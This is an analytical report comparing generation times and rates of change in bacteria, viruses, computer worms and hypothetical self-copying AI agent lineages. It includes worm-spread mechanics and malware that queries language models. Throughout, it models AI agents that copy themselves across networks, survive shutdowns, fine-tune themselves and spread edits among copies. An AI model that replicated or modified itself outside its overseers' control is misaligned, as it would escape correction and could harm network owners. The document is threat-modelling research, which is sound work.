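Chan, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the generation time for SARS-CoV-2 transmission using United States household data*, applied the same method to 745 households and estimated a generation time of 3.5 days for the Omicron variant, or 3.0 within the household. They compare this with earlier estimates of 5.9 days for the original virus, 5.5 for the Alpha variant and 4.7 for Delta. The decline may be due to changes in the virus, growing immunity or changes in behaviour, which the data do not separate. Estimates also vary with place and method. *Estimation of the incubation period and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* used contact tracing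 in the Italian province of Reggio Emilia and obtained 7.1 days for Alpha and 6.5 for Delta.

Household studies can't measure how long either virus takes to spread from one cell to the next. That probably takes less than a day, so several generations of infected cells would pass before one person infects another.

### Burst size

A bacterium divides into two. An infected cell releases many virus particles, and the number it releases is called the burst size. *Anti-apoptotic mechanisms of HIV* gives a burst size of 25 to 200 for HIV.

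Totals for the whole body give a similar burst size. Perelson and colleagues estimated that a patient produces about 10 billion particles a day. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* (Perelson and Ribeiro, 2013) estimates that about 100 million cells are newly infected each day, which gives roughly 100 particles per cell. But the particle total depends on how quickly the body clears particles, because production has to keep up with clearance. The 1996 study put the clearance rate at about 3 per day, while the 2003 study used 23, which would raise the burst size to nearly 800.

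Most HIV particles never infect a cell. Early in an infection, before the immune system responds and while there are many cells to infect, each infected cell infects about eight others, which is three doublings in one two-day generation. If *E. coli* divides every 15 hours and no cells die, it also multiplies eightfold in about two days (45 hours). The two populations would grow at about the same rate, although HIV's generation time is about three times as long.

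An experiment with HIV in cell cultures also shows that growth rate depends on more than generation time. The virus can spread through the liquid or directly between cells that touch, and shaking the culture prevents the second route. *Cell-to-cell infection by HIV contributes over half of virus infection* reports a generation time of 2.2 days in the still culture and 2.5 days in the shaken one, with growth rates of 1.86 and 0.49 per day. The growth rate was almost four times as high in the still culture, mostly because each infected cell there infected more cells.

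A larger number of offspring also lets selection act more strongly within one generation. A bacterial variant can at most double in number per generation, whereas an HIV variant can increase eightfold if each cell it infects leads to eight more infected cells, while its competitors only replace themselves.

### Viruses that wait

HIV inserts its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. In a small share of these cells, mostly resting immune cells, the virus stays dormant until something activates the cell. Perelson and Ribeiro cite an analysis in which this latent reservoir could persist for as long as 60 years. *Intact HIV DNA decays in children* estimates a half-life of 31 months for children's long-lived infected cells with complete viral genes. It estimates 990 months for those with defective viral genes, but these cells don't affect the generation time because defective viruses normally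 leave no offspring.

A few very long generation times can dominate the mean. Perelson and colleagues attribute at least 99% of the virus in an untreated patient's blood to recently infected cells. If 99% of new infections came from cells infected two days earlier and the other 1% from cells infected three years earlier, the mean generation time would be almost 13 days, but the median would be two days. A study of a population like this should therefore report both the mean and the median.

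Latency also preserves old variants. *Effect of the Latent Reservoir on the Evolution of HIV* finds in a model that a large reservoir can considerably delay evolution within a patient, while one about a tenth as large as the active population has almost no effect. HIV's genes change two to six times more slowly across an epidemic than within a patient. One explanation discussed in *New insights into the evolutionary rate of HIV-1* is that transmitted viruses often come from the reservoir and have been through fewer generations than the patient's other viruses.

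An agent restored from an old backup would likewise bring back an early scaffold and set of notes after the rest of the lineage had changed.

### Why no single ratio applies to agents

For the five species of bacteria, a generation in the wild takes between 1.7 and 50 times as long as in the laboratory. Even among bacteria, laboratory speed is not a good guide to speed in the wild. *Investigating Evolutionary Rate Variation in Bacteria* found no significant correlation between a species' doubling time in the laboratory and the rate at which it accumulates mutations in nature. A typical ratio from bacteria is therefore not a reliable way to adjust the copying times of agents, which also come from tests with unusually good conditions.

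The causes of the gap between laboratory and host generation times are more useful for understanding agents than its size. The clearest cause is limited food, and the equivalent for agents is limited computing power. If the number of machines within reach doubles once a day, a lineage that has already filled them can double at most once a day, whether a copy takes one hour or six.

In the tuberculosis experiment, immune cells killed bacteria almost as fast as the bacteria divided, but the survivors still divided every 38 hours. Shutdowns would similarly remove some agents without stopping the rest from copying themselves.

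Waiting, whether for money or in storage, could lengthen an agent's copying interval far more than it does for most bacteria.

If agents can copy themselves within one company's network much more easily than they can reach another company, a lineage might fill a network in hours but take months to enter the next. It would then have two generation times, as HIV does, and the shorter one would be of little use for estimating how fast the lineage spreads between companies.

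Applying the ratios for the five bacteria to the low estimate of an agent's copying interval, one hour, gives a range of about two hours to two days. The central estimate of three days is above that range. The agent spends nearly all of that time saving for rent, a delay that the bacterial ratios do not include.

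## Malware: how fast it copies itself and how fast new variants appear

Computer worms are in some ways a closer comparison for self-copying agents than bacteria, because they spread over the same networks and run on the same kinds of machine. A worm is malware (harmful software) that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. The Slammer worm doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds in 2003. Antivirus companies count about half a million new malicious files a day, but the people behind Mirai, a 2016 worm, took weeks to make major changes to it.

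The 8.5-second figure describes copying, most of the half a million files probably differ only in appearance, and the weeks are how long people took to release new features, so none of these figures measures how fast malware evolves.

### Measured doubling times

Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001 (Moore, Shannon and claffy, *Code-Red*). Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds comes from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed Mirai for seven months as it spread among home devices such as cameras and routers (*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*).

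| Worm | Doubling time | Implied mean age of parents | Machines infected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | 53 minutes | Over 359,000 in under 14 hours |
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | At least 75,000, most of them within 10 minutes |
| Mirai (2016) | 75 minutes | 1.8 hours | 64,500 in 20 hours |

The mean ages are the doubling times divided by ln(2), which assumes random copying at a constant rate and no shutdowns.

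Researchers measure how fast a worm spreads by watching addresses that no real machine uses. A worm that picks its targets at random will try some of these addresses, so researchers can estimate the amount of scanning across the whole internet from the traffic they receive. The best early data on Slammer came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, which logged every packet until a fault interrupted the logging 2 minutes and 40 seconds after the worm began to spread. Because of a bug in Slammer, some copies never tried the monitored addresses, so the number of infected machines in the first minutes is less certain than the amount of scanning.

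Antonakakis and colleagues monitored 4.7 million network addresses for seven months and recorded scans with Mirai's fingerprint from 55.4 million addresses, although the worm never infected more than about 600,000 devices at once. Internet providers often give home devices new addresses, so the study counted the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. Counting every address would have overstated Mirai's peak size by a factor of about 90, and counting an AI agent's copies by network address could cause the same kind of error.

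Mirai's 75-minute doubling time seems to be an average over its first 20 hours, since growing from one machine to 64,500 takes about 16 doublings. Growth was actually much faster at the start. A single server scanned the internet for about two hours beforehand, and when the worm appeared, 834 devices began scanning within a minute. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes. It then took almost 20 hours to reach 64,500, or about 7.8 hours per doubling.

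Antonakakis and colleagues note that Blaster, a 2003 Windows worm, doubled every 9 minutes. They suggest that Mirai was slower because it ran on weak devices with slow connections, most of its login attempts failed, or the loader, a separate program that installed Mirai on each device, was a bottleneck.

### Why a few hundred bytes outpace an agent

Code Red, Slammer and Mirai all looked for victims by trying internet addresses at random. The early growth rate of such a worm is:

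growth rate = addresses tried per second × vulnerable machines ÷ 4.3 billion

The 4.3 billion is the number of possible addresses (2^32). *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average during early growth. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. About 88,000 vulnerable machines would give the measured 8.5 seconds, which is plausible because 75,000 is a minimum.

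By the same formula, a machine infected with Code Red tried only about four addresses a second. Each thread of Code Red had to wait for a reply or time out before trying another address, and the operating system limited how many threads could run at once. Slammer never waited for a reply, so its main limit was the speed of the internet connection.

Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, so every attempt to find a vulnerable machine also sent a complete copy. An infected machine needed about 57,000 attempts to reach a vulnerable one, which took about 14 seconds at 4,000 attempts a second.

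An agent would have to search for machines with small messages and send its weights only after finding a suitable one. The weights of Qwen3.6-27B are more than 130 million times as large as Slammer's packet, and sending them to 57,000 addresses at 1 Gbit/s would take over nine months. Sending them once takes about seven minutes, in which Slammer could have doubled 50 times if it had had enough machines to infect.

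An agent also takes time to decide what to do, whereas Slammer made no such decisions. A model that produces 50 tokens a second writes about 425 tokens in 8.5 seconds, perhaps enough for a few commands. Even an API-dependent agent, which has no weights to send, would have to write the commands that set up its copy.

Slammer's small size also made it inflexible. It worked only on machines with one fault in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had already released a patch. The agent in Guan and colleagues' experiment was thousands of times slower, but it could copy itself to machines with many different weaknesses.

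### What ended the exponential growth

A worm that scans at random wastes more of its attempts as it spreads, because more of the vulnerable machines it reaches are already infected. If a share *a* of vulnerable machines is infected, the growth rate per infected machine falls to (1 − *a*) times its initial value, which is half at 50% infected and a tenth at 90%. The number of infected machines therefore follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and the scanning from Code Red matched this curve closely.

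Slammer followed the curve only at first. If only a shortage of uninfected machines had limited it, it would have spread from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in less than three minutes. The actual time is uncertain, but Moore and colleagues put it at 10 minutes or less. After about three minutes, the worm was making more than 55 million tries a second in total, and growth slowed because its copies were competing for bandwidth. If all 75,000 machines were infected by then, each was making about 730 tries a second, less than a fifth of the early average.

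An agent lineage could also slow itself down in this way. Copies that share a pool of GPUs or one API account would compete for its capacity, perhaps long before the lineage ran out of machines.

Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did little to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could.

Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September 2016, reached about 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to roughly 100,000 by late February. Restarting a device removed the worm, but the device could soon catch it again. In Hajime, another network of infected home devices, the median infection lasted about five hours. If Mirai's infections lasted as long and ended at random, their average length was about seven hours, and Mirai would have gone through a generation in about that time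 even while the number of infected devices barely changed.

In late March 2018, Hajime gained a new way to infect devices, and the number of active devices doubled almost immediately. This does not necessarily mean that each copy worked faster, since the new method also let Hajime infect devices that it could not infect before.

### Half a million new files a day

Polymorphic malware changes the contents of its file but not the program's behaviour. It might encrypt its code with a new key for each copy or add instructions that have no effect. Antivirus software that looks only for exact matches with known files will miss the new copy.

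Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the company's systems found an average of 500,000 malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025, up 7% on the previous year. AV-TEST, a German institute that tests antivirus products, gives a figure of over 450,000 a day on its website, in *Malware*, but it was already giving that figure in July 2022, so this is not a new count. AV-TEST (2019) counted 376,639 new samples a day in 2018.

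The Kaspersky and AV-TEST figures can't be combined into one trend, because AV-TEST counts "potentially unwanted applications" as well as malware and each organisation sees a different selection of files. Companies commonly tell files apart by a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single byte produces a new hash, and a program built for three types of processor has three different hashes.

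Mirai gives some idea of how many malware files there can be for each meaningfully different version. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 distinct Mirai files and analysed the 74% built for the three most common processor types. Those roughly 760 files contained only 48 different lists of usernames and passwords, or about 16 files per list.

At 500,000 a day, a new malicious file appears every 0.17 seconds. That interval is for all malware combined, so it is not a generation time. Similarly, about four people are born every second worldwide, although a human generation lasts decades.

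### Are most new variants neutral?

Biologists call a mutation neutral if it makes no difference to survival or reproduction. Most polymorphic variants seem neutral in this sense. A worm with a new encryption key infects the same machines at the same speed as before. The changes also don't build on one another, since the thousandth variant is usually no better than the first. If an operator makes each variant from the same original, it doesn't inherit the changes made to earlier ones.

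The opposing argument is that a copy's appearance can determine how long it survives. Suppose that each infected machine infects one more per day, and that antivirus software removes files it recognises after an average of one day and other files after an average of ten. A recognised variant has a growth rate of zero, because it is removed as fast as it spreads, while a new, unrecognised variant grows at 0.9 per day. If the two start out equally common, the new variant outnumbers the old one by 90 to 1 after five days. Influenza viruses gain a similar advantage when their surface proteins change and antibodies from earlier infections no longer recognise them.

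This advantage lasts only until the antivirus company adds the new file to its list. AV-TEST notes that many samples are active only for a short time. Changing the file's appearance also doesn't help against software that detects malware by its behaviour. The lasting adaptation is the ability to keep producing new disguises. Gaining this ability is an important change, but most of the files the program then produces are closer to neutral mutations.

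### How long working revisions take

Mirai's early history shows how far apart the larger changes were.

| Date in 2016 | Change | Time since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 August | Mirai starts to spread | |
| Mid-September | It gets a new way to find its control servers and hides itself better | About 6 weeks |
| 29 September | A new sample removes competing malware more aggressively | About 2 weeks |
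| 26 November | Some variants start to infect routers in a new way | 8 weeks |

These are the dates when the changes appeared in collected files or network traffic, so the authors may have written them earlier. The authors also made smaller changes in between, such as adding passwords.

Between 7 August and 30 September, people uploaded 24 different Mirai files to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. That is one every two or three days, far more often than Mirai gained major features.

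On 30 September, somebody published Mirai's source code, and other operators began to make their own versions. Between 2 November and 28 February, Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 new sets of usernames and passwords, or about one every two and a half days. They also found 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators. If the new sets were spread evenly across these groups, each group made one about every 80 days. More operators can therefore make the whole family change faster, even if no operator works faster.

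Mirai did not rewrite itself, so people set the pace of these revisions. Infected devices reported new victims to a server, and the loader then installed whatever version its operator was using, so a device could not pass on any improvement of its own. This was true throughout the almost 200 generations that Mirai would have gone through between 29 September and 26 November, at about seven hours per generation.

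Frequent changes did not guarantee success either. One group of servers that quickly added several new passwords ranked only 19th of the 33 groups in lookups at a large American internet provider, a rough measure of size. The group with the most lookups showed no changes in its files. But within days after the new infection method appeared on 26 November, the number of infected devices peaked at 600,000. It then fell, probably because Deutsche Telekom soon patched its routers.

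Mirai is a single family, and its source code was public for most of this period, so other malware may well change at a different pace.

### Malware that asks a language model for new code

A language model could in principle do some of the work of human malware writers. PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, was an early attempt to have malware use one to rewrite itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, describes several versions. One contains a prompt for Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour so that antivirus software won't recognise it, and to keep the rewriting instructions so that each new version can request another.

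One version of PROMPTFLUX was designed to rewrite itself every hour, but Google did not report that any lineage had kept this up. In another version, the developer had disabled the function that would replace the old code. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the malware was still in development or testing and could not yet break into a device or network. PROMPTFLUX also relied on an API key written into its code, and Google disabled the assets associated with the operation.

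Even if PROMPTFLUX's hourly rewriting worked, errors would build up unless something tested each version. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of leaving the program able to rewrite itself again, only 29% of lines of descent would still have that ability after a day. Ren and colleagues' coding agents had a similar problem when nothing checked that their new code would run. The hourly rewrites would also be polymorphism, because they would mostly change the program's appearance rather than add features.

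In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described PROMPTFLUX as experimentation. It did confirm other uses of language models in malware:

- CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian groups used against Ukrainian organisations, contain filler code written by a language model. LONGSTREAM checks the daylight-saving setting 32 times for no useful purpose. The attackers apparently had this code written in advance, and Google does not describe either program as rewriting itself.
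- PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. The model controls some of the program's actions but does not change its code.

HONESTCUE comes closer to PROMPTFLUX because it requests code from Gemini while it runs. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on Google's findings in February, describes it as requesting C# code for a particular task and then executing it. Google's May report instead describes requests for disguised code in another language, but its wording nearly matches the 2025 report's description of PROMPTFLUX, so the February account may be more reliable. Neither account describes one rewritten version producing another.

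Language models may have done more to speed up revision by helping human malware authors. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that attackers were becoming more productive at developing malware with AI. It did not say how many days this saved between working versions.

### Which malware figure fits each AI event

The best comparison for an agent's copying interval is the time a worm takes to infect its next machine. Code Red is a fairer benchmark than Slammer because Code Red had to exchange messages with a target before sending itself. Its implied time of 53 minutes happens to be almost the same as the 54 minutes per copy in Palisade's chain, but Code Red spent most of its time searching among 4.3 billion addresses, while Palisade's agents already had their targets' locations.

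The nearest equivalent to the editing cycle is the time between working revisions by one operator. The rate at which a whole malware family changes is misleading because it depends on how many people are making changes. The comparison should also exclude edits that only alter appearance, such as rewording a prompt without changing its effect. PROMPTFLUX's hourly schedule is not yet a usable benchmark because nobody has shown that the malware produces a series of working versions.

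The fine-tuning cycle has no close equivalent in malware, because ordinary worms have no trained weights. The nearest equivalent is a major revision, such as Mirai's new infection method, which took weeks to appear and let it infect machines it couldn't infect before. But programmers can usually tell what new code does by reading it, whereas fine-tuning may change a model in ways they can find only by testing it.

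The daily count of new files is not a good benchmark for how often agents copy themselves, edit their scaffolds or change their weights. If a thousand agents each saved one new note an hour, they would produce 24,000 new files a day, even if none of them did any of these things.

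## Comparing rates of change per generation and per unit of time

One lineage can change faster than another per generation but more slowly per day. Suppose one lineage of agents cuts its setup time by 10% per generation, and each generation lasts ten days. A second lineage cuts its setup time by only 2% per generation, but its generations last one day. The first lineage improves five times as fast per generation, but after ten days its setup time has fallen by 10%, while the second lineage's has fallen by about 18%.

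The rate of change per generation measures how much a lineage gains from each round of reproduction, while the rate per day indicates how soon its members will differ from today's. Comparing agents with microbes and malware requires both rates, because the Slammer worm could copy itself in seconds while an agent on cheap hardware might need weeks.

### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with a short formula:

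R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average parent and the average member of the population, counting each parent once per offspring. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that the offspring inherit. R, the response, is the resulting change in the population's average. Dividing by the generation time T gives the change per unit of time:

R/T = h² × S ÷ T

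Suppose agents take 60 minutes on average to set up a copy, while those that become parents take 50. Half of this ten-minute difference comes from better scaffolds, and half from fast machines that the copies will not have. The heritability is then 0.5, and the next generation averages 55 minutes. Setup time falls by 1.7 minutes a day if the mean age of parents is three days, and by 0.26 minutes a day if it is 19 days.

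Stronger selection can lengthen the generation time. A dairy breeder who waits to see how much milk a bull's daughters give will choose better bulls, which raises S, but the wait adds years to T. An agent lineage that tests its members for a month before letting them copy themselves would face the same trade-off.

The breeder's equation covers only selection, so it leaves out any time agents save by editing their own scaffolds to shorten setup. That gain belongs to the other term of the Price equation, the average change from parent to offspring.

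### Darwins and haldanes

Biologists have a unit for each kind of rate. The darwin measures proportional change per million years:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) ÷ time in millions of years

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average values of a trait at the start and the end, so one darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) in a million years. The haldane measures change per generation, in standard deviations:

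rate in haldanes = (mean₂ − mean₁) ÷ (standard deviation × number of generations)

The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich, who formalised the haldane, used logarithms of the measurements for this unit too. *A novel meta‐analytical approach to improve systematic review of rates and patterns of microevolution* points out that multiplying haldanes by the number of generations gives Cohen's d, the usual measure of the size of a difference between two groups.

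House mice can illustrate the conversion between darwins and haldanes. *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* compared head lengths in 2007 and 2016 in a population with a generation time of 263 days, so the nine years spanned about 12.5 generations. Suppose head length in such a population increased by 2%, and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm was 0.04. The logarithm would rise by 0.0198 in 0.000009 million years, a rate of 2,200 darwins. In haldanes, the rate would be 0.0198 ÷ (0.04 × 12.5), or 0.04. An animal with a 20-year generation time, the same standard deviation and the same rate in darwins would change at 1.1 haldanes. It would evolve as fast as the mice per year, but 28 times as fast per generation.

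The haldane is easy to miscalculate. Geiger, Sanchez-Villagra and Lindholm (2023), in *Correction*, report that they had divided each average in the mouse study by its own standard deviation, when the formula needs one pooled standard deviation for both. This error can show change even when the average stays the same. If the average logarithm stays at 3.0 while the standard deviation goes from 0.040 to 0.041, the mistaken formula gives about −0.15 haldanes over 12.5 generations, nearly four times the size of the real change in the example.

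Haldanes also require a generation time. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* used darwins partly because researchers often have to estimate the generation times of fossil species from body size, which makes haldanes questionable for studying how body size evolves. It would be similarly circular to estimate an agent's copying interval from the size of its weights and then use that interval to study how the size evolved per generation.

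Calculating a rate in darwins requires only two averages and their dates, so the unit can be applied to software. The best score in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks, a rate of 24 million darwins. The highest of the 503 biological rates in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* is about 298,000 darwins, and the highest of its 573 rates for human culture is about 615,000. But rates measured over intervals as short as two weeks are nearly always high.

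### Why short studies find fast evolution

Gingerich found that measured rates of evolution fall as the interval gets longer. *Fluctuating selection* writes the relationship as a power law:

rate = a × (elapsed time)^z

The exponent z is close to −1 for intervals of up to 10 million generations. At exactly −1, an interval ten times as long gives a tenth of the rate, so the total change is about the same over ten generations as over ten thousand. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's score had stayed at 50% for ten years after its rise, its rate of improvement measured over the whole period would be about 92,000 darwins instead of 24 million.

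A biological explanation for the lower rates measured over long intervals is that selection may hold a trait near a very slow-moving optimum, so the trait wanders a little in each generation but never gets far. *Fluctuating selection* favours this explanation. A long interval is also more likely to include reversals, which cancel out in the net change but would show up as fast evolution in shorter studies.

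The statistical explanation is that time is the denominator of every rate, so plotting a rate against time tends to give a falling curve. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) attributes the pattern to measurement error, which is about as large in a study of one summer as in a study of a million years and therefore adds far more to the rate when divided by the shorter time.

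For example, suppose an agent always has a 33% chance of success, and researchers estimate its success rate twice, using 60 trials each time. The two estimates will differ by about 7 percentage points on average, purely by chance. The agent will therefore seem to change by 7 points a day if the tests are a day apart, but by only 0.2 points a day if they are 30 days apart.

O'Meara and Beaulieu tested the idea by shuffling data. They took five collections of rates, covering DNA changes, body size, the formation of species and recent extinctions, and separated each rate into an amount of change and a length of time. Then they paired the amounts with the times at random. In the largest collection, this could pair the change in water fleas over one summer with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. A curve fitted to the real data in that collection explained 86.9% of the variation in rates,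 and curves fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. Shuffling made a larger difference for the DNA data, so those rates seem to contain more information about time.

The shuffling result is strong evidence that plots of rate against interval reveal little about how evolution changes speed. It is weaker evidence for measurement error as the cause, because shuffling the amounts of change would also make no difference if stabilising selection kept them the same over any interval. O'Meara and Beaulieu also looked at body-size rates measured over identical intervals, which typically varied by 59% of their average, but they acknowledge that this variation does not separate errors from natural differences. Most of the slope therefore probably comes from dividing by the interval, but the reason the amount of change is roughly constant is still unresolved.

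Their advice to compare rates only over similar intervals holds under both explanations. For example, an agent's rate of change over two weeks can be compared with that of a bacterial culture over two weeks, but not with that of mice over nine years.

### Mutations per replication and changes per year

Geneticists avoid some of these difficulties by counting changes in DNA. The mutation rate counts new changes between parent and offspring. The substitution rate counts only changes that become established in lineages that survive. For neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm, a simple argument connects the two. If each of N individuals has U new mutations, N × U mutations appear in each generation. Each has a 1 in N chance of eventually spreading to everyone, so U mutations per generation become established, whatever the population size. With a generation time of T:

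neutral substitutions per unit of time = U ÷ T

*Generation time, life history and the substitution rate of neutral mutations* explains that T in this formula is the mean age of parents. The same measure suits estimates of how fast agents adapt.

If U is similar in two species, the one with shorter generations should accumulate changes faster per year, which biologists call the generation-time effect. According to *Estimates of the Mutation Rate per Year*, early work found that rodents had diverged about twice as far as primates from their common ancestor, and later studies found the effect in plants, invertebrates and bacteria. In the comparison of bacteria described earlier, though, laboratory doubling times did not predict the rates in nature.

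The effect is partial because not all mutations arise when cells copy their DNA. *Heterogeneous Genomic Molecular Clocks in Primates* found that changes at sites where a common chemical modification makes the DNA unstable depend more on time than on the number of generations. These changes make up over a quarter of the differences between humans and chimpanzees.

*Interpreting the Dependence of Mutation Rates on Age and Time* gives the condition under which generation time does not affect the mutation rate per unit of time. Suppose each generation adds a fixed number of mutations, A, plus c more for each unit of time the parent waits before reproducing. If the generation time is T, the rate per unit of time is A/T + c, which does not depend on T when A is zero.

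Agents could fall anywhere between these extremes. Suppose a parent makes two changes to each copy while setting it up, and every running agent adopts an edit every three days. If the copying interval is three days, a line of descent gains one change a day. If the interval is 30 days, it gains 0.4 a day. Making the generation ten times as long slows the rate of change by a factor of only 2.5, because agents keep adopting edits at the same rate between copies.

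### From viruses to bacteria

*SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) by the numbers* converts a coronavirus's mutation rate per replication cycle into a rate per year. Each site in the genome has about a one-in-a-million chance of mutating per cycle, and a cycle takes about 10 hours. At nearly 1,000 cycles a year, that gives about one change per thousand sites per year, which matches the rate in sequenced genomes. BioNumbers' *Overall rates of nucleotide substitution*, citing a review by Duffy, Shackelton and Holmes, reports that most RNA viruses are within a factor of ten of that figure.

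The table compares the coronavirus with *E. coli* and herpes simplex virus 1, whose rates come from *Developing an Appropriate Evolutionary Baseline Model for the Study of Human Cytomegalovirus*. The values in the last column are yearly changes divided by mutations per generation, except for the coronavirus value, which comes from the length of a cycle.

| | Mutations per site per generation | Changes per site per year | Generations per year |
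| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronavirus | 10^−6 | 10^−3 | About 900 |
| *E. coli* | 2.5 × 10^−10 | 1.4 × 10^−7 | 567 |
| Herpes simplex virus 1 | 5.9 × 10^−8 to 1.0 × 10^−7 | 3.0 × 10^−8 to 1.4 × 10^−7 | 0.3 to 2.4 |

The herpes virus mutates at least 230 times as fast as *E. coli* per generation, but it changes no faster per year, and perhaps only a fifth as fast. This is probably because the virus spends long periods dormant in nerve cells.

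This reversal depends on how researchers measured the yearly rate. Sanjuán (2012), in *From Molecular Genetics to Phylodynamics*, used only estimates from samples with known dates, usually years or decades apart. These estimates include the herpes virus, and none is below about 10^−6 per year, which is seven times the rate of *E. coli*. Estimates based on events deep in the past are generally lower. *Modeling of Mutational Events in the Evolution of Viruses* describes gaps of several orders of magnitude between short-term and deep estimates for viruses, and lists recombination and changing selection among the possible causes. The *E. coli* rate also comes from samples taken in different years, so the dated estimates are the fairer comparison, and they show the virus changing faster both per generation and per year.

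Sanjuán compared mutation rates for 23 viruses with yearly rates for 84. Among viruses that mutate slowly, the yearly rate rises in proportion to the mutation rate. The fit implies about one infected cell after another every 10 hours, if 27% of mutations are effectively neutral. Among viruses that mutate quickly, including influenza and HIV, the yearly rate levels off, because most copies of a useful or neutral mutation end up in genomes that also carry harmful ones. The model is:

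yearly rate = a × μ × e^(−bμG)

Here μ is the mutation rate per site, G is the number of sites in the genome, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The yearly rate peaks when each genome gets about 0.27 mutations per infection. The fastest group already exceeds this, and tripling its mutation rate would make it evolve 48 times more slowly.

*Cell Tropism Predicts Long-term Nucleotide Substitution Rates of Mammalian RNA Viruses* likewise found no significant correlation between mutation rates and yearly substitution rates. The viruses with high yearly rates were those that infect epithelial cells, which line the body's surfaces.

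DNA-based microbes are well below the peak. Under Drake's rule, they have about 0.003 mutations per genome per generation, regardless of genome size. The rate for *E. coli*, which has about 4.6 million sites, is roughly 0.001. If the number per genome is nearly constant, differences in how fast these microbes accumulate changes per year come mainly from their generation times.

An agent lineage could reach a similar peak. When the coding system ELITE stopped checking that its edited programs would run, its final agents did worse than its starting agent, and faster editing would only have added more broken programs.

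### How long a useful variant takes to spread

A useful change has little effect on a lineage until many agents carry it. Suppose that one agent in a population of N has a growth rate higher than the others' by s. The ratio of variants to other agents starts at 1 to N − 1 and grows by a factor of e^(st) in time t. The variant makes up half of the population when the ratio reaches 1:

e^(st) = N − 1, so t = ln(N − 1) ÷ s

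With N = 10,000 and s = 0.05 per day, this takes 9.21 ÷ 0.05, or about 184 days.

A variant's growth advantage is its proportional gain in copies divided by the mean age of parents. An agent that makes 15% more copies therefore has an advantage of 0.05 per day when the mean age is three days, and 3.6 per day when it is one hour. The variant takes about 61 generations to reach half of the population whatever the mean age, which is two and a half days if the mean age is one hour and over three years if it is 19 days.

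Population size matters much less than generation time, because the formula contains only the logarithm of population size. At an advantage of 0.05 per day, a variant needs 92 days in a population of 100 and 276 days in a population of a million.

The formula assumes that the first variant's line survives, but it often won't. In a population of constant size where agents copy themselves and stop about once every three days on average, a variant with this advantage has an 87% chance of dying out while it is still rare. The same useful edit would have to arise about eight times, on average, before one line survived.

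### When an edit reaches every copy at once

An agent that can send files to other agents can spread a change without waiting for its descendants to multiply. At 100 Mbit/s, sending a 350 MB adapter to 10,000 agents one after another takes about three days, whereas the variant would take 184 days to reach half of them through descendants alone. Sending a 100 KB scaffold change to all 10,000 would take under two minutes.

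If every agent installs the edit on arrival, the lineage changes without natural selection, as it does when all agents read one shared file. In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and the trait is then zero, and the whole change comes from the difference between parent and offspring.

Natural selection returns when some agents have the edit and others do not, and the difference affects how many copies they make. Some agents could lack the edit because it failed to reach their part of the lineage or because they refuse files from outside. Selection would then also act on the habit of accepting edits, and agents that accept everything would do better only while the edits help them make more copies.

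An agent that tests ten edits and sends out the best one is closer to breeding. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. An agent that picks edits by its own test does the selecting that humans do in a breeder scenario.

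### AI cycles beside bacteria, viruses and malware

The times below come from the earlier estimates for each kind of event. The agent figures for natural conditions are estimates for agents that pay rent, run on cheap devices or test their changes properly, because nobody has observed such a lineage outside a contained test. For worms, good conditions mean the early part of an outbreak, when uninfected machines were plentiful.

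| Replicator | Event counted | Time in good conditions | Time in natural conditions | Heritable change per event | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agent: copying interval | A working copy starts another | 1 hour | 3 to 19 days | None if the files are exact | Good for test times; otherwise weak, with an assumed income |
| AI agent: editing cycle | An agent writes an edit, tests it and adopts or drops it | 30 minutes | 8 hours to 30 days | From one word to a new scaffold; none if dropped | Fair for coding benchmarks; none for survival |
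| AI agent: fine-tuning cycle | An agent trains a small adapter and puts it into use | 1 hour | 12 hours to 4 weeks | About 170 million new numbers, with uncertain effect | Fair for training small models; weak for an agent training itself |
| *E. coli* | A cell divides | 20 minutes | 15 hours | About 0.001 mutations per genome | Good in the laboratory; indirect in the wild, with a large error |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | A cell divides | 40 minutes | 1.1 hours | About 0.003 mutations per genome, by Drake's rule | Good in the laboratory; indirect in the wild |
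| HIV | One infected cell infects another | 1 day | 1 to 2 days | About 0.4 mutations per genome, the average for retroviruses and similar viruses | Good, from several methods |
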